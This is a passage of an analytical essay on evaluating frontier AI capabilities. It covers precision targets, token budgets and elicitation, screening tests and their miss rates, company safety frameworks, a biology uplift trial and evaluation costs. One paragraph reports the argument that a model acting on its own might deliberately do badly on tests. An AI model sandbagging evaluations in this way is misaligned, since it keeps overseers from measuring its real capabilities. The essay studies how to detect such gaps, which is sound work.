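The simulation also treated every rating as independent, although a strict rater tends to be strict about everything. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. On the toxicity data, this raised the number needed for a majority-vote comparison from 500 to 2,500. The first team couldn't afford to check its results on newly collected ratings, so 1,000 is better treated as a starting point than a target.

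### Where the target comes from

The main objection to the statistical approach is that it shows how to meet a precision target but not how to choose one. Pilditch used the same target width in all nine settings and suggests tighter limits for high-stakes safety tests and looser ones for early surveys. The choice greatly affects how many trials are needed. In a separate check on two pass-or-fail benchmarks and WritingBench, narrowing the width from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the total number of trials from 117 to 608.

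A width chosen without regard to the decision can be too narrow or too wide. If the committee's 20% line had applied to the GPQA run, where the model scored about 50%, a few dozen trials would have been enough to show that the model was above the line, and more than 700 would have been unnecessary. If the line had been at 49%, even all 815 trials would not have shown which side of it the model was on.

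The objection is fair, but the method is still useful when combined with others. Harm ratings and value-of-information calculations can supply the target, and optstop can then determine how many trials are needed to meet it. The target has to leave room for errors that the interval omits. The committee has only ±4 of its ±5 points left after grading uncertainty, so it should ask for a width of at most 0.08 rather than 0.10. It would need an even smaller width to allow for the choice of tasks.

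An evaluator can also set the target at whatever interval width the budget allows and then truthfully report that the test met it. This is another reason to record the target beforehand, along with the decision it is meant to inform.

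## Finding the full capability before refining the estimate

A committee can use optstop to get a narrow interval even if the test limits the model too much to show its full capability. Suppose a model can complete 40% of the committee's hacking tasks with a token budget of 50 million (the amount of text it may read and write during one attempt), but only 15% with 2 million. If the committee uses the smaller budget, 100 trials will put the success rate at 15% ± 7 points, and 10,000 trials will put it at 15% ± 0.7. The extra trials reduce the typical error relative to the 40% rate only from 25.3 points to 25.0, and they make the committee more confident that the model is below the committee's 20% line.

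If every trial used its whole budget, 50 trials at 50 million tokens would use as many tokens as 1,250 trials at 2 million. The 1,250 shorter trials would give 15% ± 2, and the 50 longer ones would give 40% ± 14. The estimate from the longer trials is much less precise, but it correctly shows that the model is above the threshold.

Evaluators who worry about hidden abilities start with elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or computing power. They also try to make the tasks realistic.

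### What larger token budgets reveal

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, measured how much the token budget matters. It tested six models on five benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI released the models between May 2025 and March 2026, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model tried each task ten times, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the software ended the run if the model kept repeating itself. When a run's text passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier parts with the model's own summary.

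| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (upper end) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 9.3 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line computer work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
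| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On the first two benchmarks, the gain varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks.

The two software gains are small partly because some evaluators already allow many tokens on those tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software performance by about 25%. AISI doesn't specify whether that gain is relative or in percentage points, but it is probably relative, because AISI's figure of about 22% for Humanity's Last Exam can't be in points. The average gain on that test from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was only 9 points, or 12 in the runs with feedback. If the software figure is relative too, success rates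 that ended near 66% would have started near 53%, a gain of about 13 points. An evaluator who stopped TerminalBench at 1 million tokens would miss much more than one who stopped at 7 million.

McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results from two hacking tests. One was a set of 71 short exercises, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes joint work with Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On a set of 71, that would be about six tasks, too few to measure the gain precisely, but they were among the harder tasks, which matter most to the committee. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

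The models in the study are no longer the latest. The newer models in the study generally gained more from large budgets, so testing today's models with a small budget may underestimate their capabilities even more.

Systematic error is not always the bigger problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the token budget beyond 16 million added 0.3 points, while the sampling error from 100 tasks is about ±9 points. Extra money there would be better spent on more tasks. A small pilot at two token budgets would show which error is larger.

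### Failures at the token limit

When a run reaches its token limit without a solution, the evaluator learns only that success would have taken more tokens, if it was possible at all. Statisticians call this a censored observation, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical trial. Scoring the run as a plain failure assumes that more tokens would never have produced a solution.

Suppose that of 100 runs with a budget of 2 million tokens, 15 succeed, 25 end with a wrong answer and 60 are still working at the limit. Even if the 25 wrong answers are final, the success rate with more tokens could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. More runs at the same limit would measure both bounds more precisely but wouldn't bring them closer together. The evaluator could instead pick 24 of the 60 unfinished runs at random and let them continue to 50 million tokens. If 10 of them succeed, the estimate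 is 15% + 60% × 10/24 = 40%, give or take about 13 points.

Continuing an old run isn't quite the same as starting a long one. METR, which tests AI agents on long tasks, points out in a note on metrics of model ability that someone expecting to work for a week will choose a different strategy from someone expecting to work for a day (METR, 2026). Ideally, METR would tell both agents and human testers their budget and how they will be scored.

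An evaluator can tell how much censoring occurred by recording how each run ended. Among runs with feedback, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench had used up their tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the other failed runs ended because the model kept giving the same answer. More tokens alone wouldn't have helped those runs much, but better tools or prompts might have.

Censoring affects long tasks most. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. The relationship is roughly a power law:

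tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If a one-hour task needs 2 million, a 20-hour task needs 16 to 40 million, which fits the result for The Last Ones. But the fit is loose, and extending it much further is risky. AISI also estimates that a week's work takes billions of tokens, far more than the formula gives from the same starting point, possibly because the data include only tasks that some agent solved and so leave out any that needed more tokens than the limit allowed.

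Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why costs rise. Agents now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, and they may use more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second makes AI more expensive relative to human labour, so a rising token count doesn't by itself mean that models are becoming wasteful.

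Evaluators would save a lot of compute if they could predict the results of long runs from short ones. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues had some success at this in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, using a statistical model that allows for censoring. With 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens, they could tell successive generations of models apart, whereas the full evaluation took five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks. However, they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs may therefore be enough to rank models, but the committee still needs long runs to find out whether a model has gained a dangerous skill.

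*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes another way such predictions can go wrong. Agents often seem less likely to fail per hour of work as tasks get longer, which could mean that they become more reliable after surviving the early stages. But differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one. With equal numbers of both, 30% of runs fail in the first hour. Most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so only about 24% of them fail in the second hour, although neither kind of task has become safer. One run of each task isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart, but repeated runs of the same tasks are, so repetition is useful here even though it adds little precision to an average.

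### Where a larger budget helps most

AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes. A hacking agent can try an exploit and see whether it works, and a programming agent can run its code. An agent giving medical advice has no such test, which may be why long runs helped so little on HealthBench. The committee should therefore give its hacking tasks large token budgets, while a hospital testing medical advice would probably benefit more from additional conversations or better graders.

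Feedback from the evaluator can have a similar effect. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeatedly raised success by 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. Someone asking a real expert question usually has no answer key, so the 25-point gain overstates what that person would get. A hacker does get this feedback, because it's clear whether each attempt to break in has worked.

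The evaluator also has to decide whether to spend the tokens on one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Splitting the budget raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. On HealthBench, the share of conversations with at least one answer above a fixed quality mark rose from 50% to 78%. So the early levelling-off applies to longer runs and doesn't show that the models had already given their best answers. A patient would still need a way to tell which of the ten answers was best.

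For hard tasks that need a lot of work, a few medium-length sessions may be better than one long session or many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that once an agent has summarised its earlier work a few times, continuing improves its results no faster than starting again and keeping the best attempt. On one shape-packing problem with 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by even more.

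A bigger budget doesn't help if the agent doesn't use it. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model, but *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, by joelbkr, reports that several models stopped after two to four hours on average. The evaluator may have to prompt such agents to keep working or restart them before the score reflects what they can do.

### Ceiling and typical performance

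METR treats an agent's score as a function, s(x), of the money, time or tokens it uses. If the curve flattens early, one score at a reasonable budget is enough. If it keeps rising, the evaluator has to decide which part of the curve matters to the person using the result.

For buyers, METR suggests an expenditure-adjusted score. This is the score a free tool would need to be worth as much to the buyer as the agent is, after subtracting what the buyer spends on it, at the spending level that gives the largest net benefit. Suppose a summariser gets 60% of reports right for $100 a month, 70% for $200 and 75% for $400. If each percentage point is worth $15 a month to an office manager, the net benefits are $800, $850 and $725. The manager should spend $200, and the summariser is then worth as much as a free one that gets about 57% right. A hospital for which each point is worth $100 a month should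 spend $400.

The manager needs to know typical performance, so a score that took exceptional effort by experts would be misleading. The committee needs to know the most that a capable attacker could get out of the model. If a model has a 40% chance of success in each independent attempt, an attacker who needs one success in five attempts will get it 92% of the time, while a firm that needs all five to succeed will get that only 1% of the time.

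The committee should still consider the ceiling because a few people would pay for 50 million tokens per task, even though most users never will. AISI's runs with that budget cost only about $10 each on average, so even a criminal with little money could afford some. The lower part of the curve also matters for safety because, as McFadyen and colleagues note, it shows what people with few resources could do, and there are many more of them. A model that reaches 30% with 2 million tokens may be more dangerous than one that needs 50 million to get there, even if both have the same ceiling.

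People who track trends need to test every model across the same wide range of token budgets. AISI estimated the longest hacking task, measured in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the most advanced models, the estimate was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. Over the past year's releases, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that saw only the low-budget results would underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving.

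Unrealistic tasks can make a model look better than it is, which matters for both kinds of user. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR rates its own tasks on 16 kinds of messiness found in real work. The average task has 3.2, and none has more than 8. The tasks have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. An agent could easily do worse on a firm's messier work than on the test. An evaluator can therefore underestimate a model's full capability by giving it too few tokens while overestimating its typical performance by setting tasks that are too tidy.

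### Whether a test can rule an ability out

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right method, and there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its limit.

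Their main example was a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory flaw. When researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. If the committee had used the first result, even a margin of 50 percentage points would have been too small.

Barnett and Thiergart distinguished misuse by people from harm by a model acting on its own. To rule out misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at bringing out the model's abilities. They can gain an advantage by testing versions without safety training, or by training a model specifically for the dangerous task. They lose much of this advantage if the developer publishes the model, because attackers can then do the same. A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human had found, or deliberately do badly in the test.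 Barnett and Thiergart thought the current approach to evaluation couldn't overcome this problem.

Researchers have since made elicitation more systematic. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025 and is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop changing as its budget grows. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined, but that the largest useful budget has grown over time. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposes changing developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic use with a lot of computing.

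None of this refutes the 2024 argument. A plateau shows only that more tokens have stopped helping with one set of tools and prompts, and McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound because they used one simple set-up. But to judge misuse, the committee needs only a reasonable estimate of what a particular kind of attacker could do with a given amount of money and skill, not an absolute upper bound. Tests can provide that estimate if the evaluators are at least as good as the attackers. For a model acting on its own, evaluators have no comparable limit on skill to rely on, so the original objection still largely applies.

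### When to stop eliciting

Maximal elicitation has no natural stopping point. METR considers reporting the score at a practical plateau, where further spending adds little, but there is no such score if the curve never flattens. METR cites AlphaCode, an earlier programming system that solved almost no problems at the first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 retries, and over 30% with a million. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. If the committee's model followed that pattern, each doubling between 2 million and 50 million tokens would have added about 5.4 points, and gaining another 5.4 would take an extra 50 million tokens per run.

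Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks this cost fell at first as the budget grew, then rose because the extra tokens went to runs that were already bound to fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for someone who wants results cheaply, but it can hide the model's full capability when a test mixes easy and hard tasks. In the committee's example, if every run used its whole budget, a success would take about 13 million tokens at the small budget and 125 million at the large one. The small budget is cheaper per success only because runs at that budget solve just the easy tasks. The committee should calculate the cost separately for the hard tasks, and remember that an attacker may be willing to pay much more than the minimum.

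The committee can also stop if the model is well above the 20% line with 10 million tokens, because better elicitation can't make it less capable. If the model is below the line, the committee should keep increasing the budget and improving the tools until they match those of the strongest attacker it is trying to stop. It should then record the budget, tools and kind of attacker next to the score, because a model that is safe against a criminal with $1,000 may not be safe against a government with $10 million.

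## Whether cheap tests can decide which risks get costly ones

Few evaluators can afford to give every model 50 million tokens per task, with the best tools, for every risk. Most schemes for dividing a testing budget therefore start with a cheap screening test and run a full test only if the screen raises a concern. Whether this is safe depends on the screen's miss rate, which is the share of dangerous systems that it clears but the full test would have flagged. People who rely on screening assume this rate is low and people who prioritize elicitation suspect it is high, but hardly anyone has measured it.

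### What a screen lets through

Suppose a government institute has 1,000 pairs of a model and a risk to check, and 50 of them are dangerous. (All figures here are invented.) The screen misses 20% of the dangerous pairs and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 harmless ones. It flags 40 dangerous pairs and 95 harmless ones, so the institute runs 135 full tests instead of 1,000. The other 865 pairs pass, including 10 dangerous ones.

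Almost 99% of the pairs the institute cleared are safe. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 95% would have been safe if it had cleared all 1,000 without any test.

A second screen with the same error rates, but errors independent of the first screen's, would catch eight of the 10 and flag about 86 more harmless pairs. The institute would run about 12 extra full tests for each extra danger it found, compared with between three and four after the first screen.

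If both screens fail for the same reason, the second adds very little. Suppose nine of the 10 missed models need 50 million tokens to show what they can do, and both screens stop at 2 million. Those nine pass both screens, and the institute still runs nearly as many extra full tests but finds at most one more dangerous model. Adding questions to the screens wouldn't help. Lowering the score that triggers a full test would catch models that just missed it, but probably not models that had too few tokens to come close.

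Anthropic (2026) admitted in the October 2024 entry of its public log of safety policy changes that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low. Still, a gap like that weakens every test that shares it, so a second screen is more useful if another team builds it with different tools and a larger token budget.

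### Screens in company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest two-stage design. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before releasing a covered model, OpenAI runs "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests that approximate whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for these tests in advance. A group of company leaders reviews the results and can decide that the model has reached the dangerous level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive takes much longer and may include laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model.

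If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action, so a model that the screen missed could go straight to release. As partial protection, the group can still ask for a deep dive, and OpenAI wants periodic deep dives to validate the scalable tests, though it doesn't say how often or on which models. It also wants the tests to have high recall (one minus the miss rate) but sets no figure. The framework was still in use in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model might meet the framework's highest threshold for hacking.

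Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release, unless the release is low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers. For later versions, Google first looks at characteristics such as size and scores on general benchmarks, and may run light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. It repeats the full assessment only if the model has become materially more capable and the gain could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

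Google sensibly measures a model's gain from the last version that had a full assessment. If it measured from the previous version instead, and a five-point gain triggered a full assessment, a model could gain four points five times in a row, 20 in all, without getting one.

Google also sets "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment. If a flagged model turns out to be far from that level, Google may adjust the threshold. This could bias the screen over time. Google investigates the models that trigger an alert, so it finds out about false alarms, but it learns much less about models that never trigger one. Monitoring after release might reveal some models that should have triggered an alert, though possibly only after they had done harm.

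Anthropic no longer seems to have a fixed two-stage test. Its May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* let it release a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic reports on the risks of all its public models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. That judgment works like a screen, but Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

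One reason may be that tests no longer show convincingly that Anthropic's models fall below its capability thresholds. In February 2026, the company wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

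### Which test for which purpose

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of advanced AI developers, describes a longer sequence in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A developer can start by comparing a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. This is usually enough for models well behind the most capable ones. If it isn't, the developer tests whether a bottleneck remains, meaning a skill that experts think holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. If none remains, people act out a large part of an attack in a safe form, some with the model and some without it. The Forum adds that developers often run these tests in parallel or go back and forth between them.

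The early steps depend on assumptions that later steps can test. Comparing benchmark scores works only if general ability tracks dangerous ability, and the Forum warns that a model could match an older one overall yet be better in a narrow, risky field. A bottleneck test works only if the experts have picked the right bottleneck.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days and cover many areas, but the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. If they show something worrying or surprising, the institute spends one or two weeks on manual elicitation and some expert testing. The top tier takes several weeks and can include a human uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

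The institute also runs uplift studies first, to decide what level of ability should cause concern, and then uses the results to calibrate the cheaper tests that track that level. It has also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area doesn't rule out concern in the others. The institute says it is an open scientific question how far lower-tier tests can substitute for higher-tier ones, and it mentions false negatives as one way the substitution could fail.

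### When cheap tests overstate the danger

In biology, the clearest evidence so far concerns false alarms. A METR (2026) post, written by someone who also co-wrote the largest laboratory trial on the subject, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Companies had been using poor benchmark scores to help rule out danger, but they could no longer do so.

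*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran with several partners. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. For eight weeks, the participants worked without a teacher and with harmless materials on tasks that resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

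The table shows the results alongside two computer-based comparisons. The virology scores come from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, and the scores for models alone include models newer than those in the trial. The other comparison comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), as summarised in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

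| Test | Without AI | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, models alone | 22% (experts) | 55–61% | 2.5–2.8 |
| Virology questions, novices using models | 22% (experts) | 28% | 1.3 |
| Computer-based biology tasks, novices | – | – | 4.16 |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Laboratory: typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

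Only four people with models and five without them completed all three core tasks. Given the interval, the models could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would have needed about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

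The models may still have helped, since people who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the pooled interval ends well below the ratio of 4.16 from computer-based tasks, so those tasks probably overstated how much the models would help a novice in a laboratory, though the two ratios don't measure quite the same thing.

Part of the shortfall appears before any laboratory work. On the virology questions, models alone scored about twice as high as novices using models. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. A screen that tests only the model doesn't measure how well novices can use it.

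Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause when they and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' chats and notebooks. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right fragments, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right ones, but many had requested wrong ones as well. Only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had been on the right track. (The people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well.)

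The models had often given wrong advice about the fragments and responded badly to poorly written prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. Their finding also suggests that a cheap screening test could have caught the wrong advice if it had used the kind of prompts novices write. The AI Security Institute recommends taking such prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced users.

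Inexperience is not a dependable safeguard either. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. In the trial, more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells.

No later laboratory trial of this size seems to have appeared. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either Beam or a rival model. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its result wasn't statistically significant.

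The laboratory trial was still worth running because it changed what people believed. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with models would finish, and 12% of those without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts.

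Biology benchmarks now flag too many models. If every leading model beats the experts, the benchmark flags them all. A screen that flagged all 1,000 of the institute's pairs would have a miss rate of zero, but it would not reduce the number of follow-up tests.

### Auditing the systems that passed

An institute routinely learns about false alarms, because it runs the full test on every flagged system. To learn about misses, it also has to run the full test on some systems that passed the screen. It should pick these at random, because staff would tend to pick the ones they already suspected. It should publish the miss rate so others can decide how far to trust the screen.

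In the invented example, 865 pairs passed the screen, and 10 of them were dangerous. A random audit of 100 would find about one of the 10 on average, and would find none 29% of the time. If it found none, as many as 24 dangerous pairs could still be among the 865. The rule of three gives 26 because it does not account for the audit covering more than a tenth of the pairs. Since the screen caught 40 dangerous pairs, its miss rate could be as high as 24/64, or 38%. Lowering that limit to 20% would require auditing about 225 pairs and finding none dangerous, which is far more than the 135 full tests that the screen triggered.

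The institute can make better use of its audits by focusing on likely misses, as long as every pair that passed has a known chance of being audited. It could audit half of the 65 pairs that scored just below the line and 5% of the other 800, or about 73 in all. Each dangerous pair it found near the line would then count as two, and each one elsewhere as 20. It should still include low scorers, because a model without enough tokens to show its ability may score far below the line.

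An audit can reveal the models a screen missed only if the full test detects them. If the full test used the same small token budget as the screen, it would miss the same models, and the institute would publish a miss rate close to zero. A trial the size of Active Site's would also be a poor standard by itself, because it would fail to detect a doubling of the odds almost two-thirds of the time.

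In the nearest existing proposal, METR suggests running laboratory trials perhaps twice a year to validate the benchmarks developers use between trials. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, so a trial for every release isn't practical. METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse, for instance by tightening safeguards on a model it still hosts.

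Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so METR expects that adding another model would be straightforward. But each model that needs its own estimate also needs its own group of participants. Biology benchmarks already flag the leading models, so trials covering only those models would reveal the benchmarks' false alarms but provide little evidence about their misses. To measure misses, the organisers would have to include some models that nobody was worried about.

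A single developer probably doesn't release enough models to estimate a miss rate by itself, and even the US government's testing centre probably doesn't test enough. Institutes and developers would therefore have to pool their audits and agree on what counts as a full test.

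## What precision costs and how to divide a budget

To show that its screen misses no more than 20% of dangerous systems, the institute would have to run about 225 full tests on systems that passed. Some full tests are expensive. One PaperBench evaluation, in which an AI agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. At that price, the 225 tests would cost about $2.1 million.

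### The price of one evaluation

The $9,500 figure for PaperBench comes from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, April 2026), a survey of prices by the EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies AI evaluation. About $8,000 of that pays for o1, an older OpenAI model, to attempt the papers, and $1,320 pays for a cheaper model to grade the attempts. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $16,600, about twice as much as the attempts. OpenAI also offers a version for about $4,200 that never runs the agent's code. It is cheaper partly because it measures less, since code that looks right can still fail when it runs.

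In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks. Their 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. They left out one combination, Claude Opus 4.1 on a set of web-browsing tasks, because they estimated it would cost $20,000.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, analysed a later version of the same leaderboard. These are the fees that model developers charged for taking one agent through each benchmark once:

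| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves competitive programming problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published research | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | Writes scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web searches | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
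| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes faults in real software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Finds its way around websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The cost depends on the model, how much text it reads and writes, and the scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and memory and controls when it retries). On the 50 software tasks, the cheapest agent cost 8 cents per task and the most expensive cost $32.

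A score near 50% on those 50 tasks has a margin of error of ±14 points. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take 385 tasks, which would cost about $1,260 at the median price and $12,320 for the most expensive agent. Narrowing it to ±1 point would cost about $31,000 and $307,000, respectively, and would require more than 9,500 new tasks.

Paying more for an agent doesn't reliably improve its score. On the web-browsing tasks, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another 42% for $171. With 300 tasks, each score could be off by five or six points, so the two were about equally good. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. AISI found that larger token budgets reveal more ability, but its budgets ran to millions of tokens, while the high setting for Anthropic's models in Kapoor and colleagues' study allowed 4,096 tokens of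 reasoning.

Most of these models are now old, and prices change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. A planner should therefore run a small pilot with the current model to measure what a run costs and how much the results vary.

Some benchmarks have a minimum cost because the agent has to train other models. MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours on a graphics processor for each of 75 data-science competitions. One pass through all 75 costs roughly $5,500, so three passes for each of six models would cost about $100,000.

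### What repeated runs add

Most published prices cover a single run of each task. Hugging Face estimates that running each task eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000 and the cost of a PaperBench evaluation to more than $75,000.

Running each task eight times is poor value for someone who wants to know how an agent would do on similar tasks in general. If repeated runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.6, eight runs per task reduce the standard error by only 19%. Using 54% more tasks, with one run each, would give the same improvement for about $62,000 in total, plus the cost of writing the extra tasks.

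Writing tasks can cost more than running them, though. If a new task costs a dollars to write and c dollars to run, and the correlation between runs is ρ, the most economical number of runs per task is about:

K = √((a/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

With invented prices of $1,000 to write a task and $100 for each run, and a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task, the best number of runs per task, K, is 2.6. Three runs per task would then give the same precision as one run per task for about 13% less money. If the tasks already exist, the writing cost, a, is zero, and the evaluator should run every task once before repeating any.

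Repeated runs are much more useful to someone who needs an agent to succeed every time. On TAU-bench, performance can drop from 60% in a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed in all eight runs. An airline that wants to let an agent change bookings unsupervised needs to know the second number, which it can't get by running each task once.

### Cutting the number of tasks

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied how much of HELM, a broad test of language models, an evaluator could leave out. HELM had about 65,000 questions in 16 core groups. With a tenth of the questions, the ranking of 37 models hardly changed. They then designed a procedure that roughly estimates a new model's rank from a few questions and uses more only if the model seems to be near the top. This reduced computation by a factor of 100 to 200, with small changes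 to the ranking.

Agent benchmarks have shrunk much less. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, because these best distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones. It removed 44–70% of tasks, making the benchmarks 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. Hugging Face concludes that benchmarks get harder to shrink as they come closer to real work.

The ratios exaggerate the difference because the benchmarks started at different sizes. Cutting HELM by a factor of 100 or 200 still leaves roughly 325 to 650 questions, but a set of 50 software tasks can't be cut that far. Ndzomga's reduced benchmarks have between 15 and 95 tasks each, far fewer than the reduced HELM. They are still expensive to run because each task takes an agent many steps.

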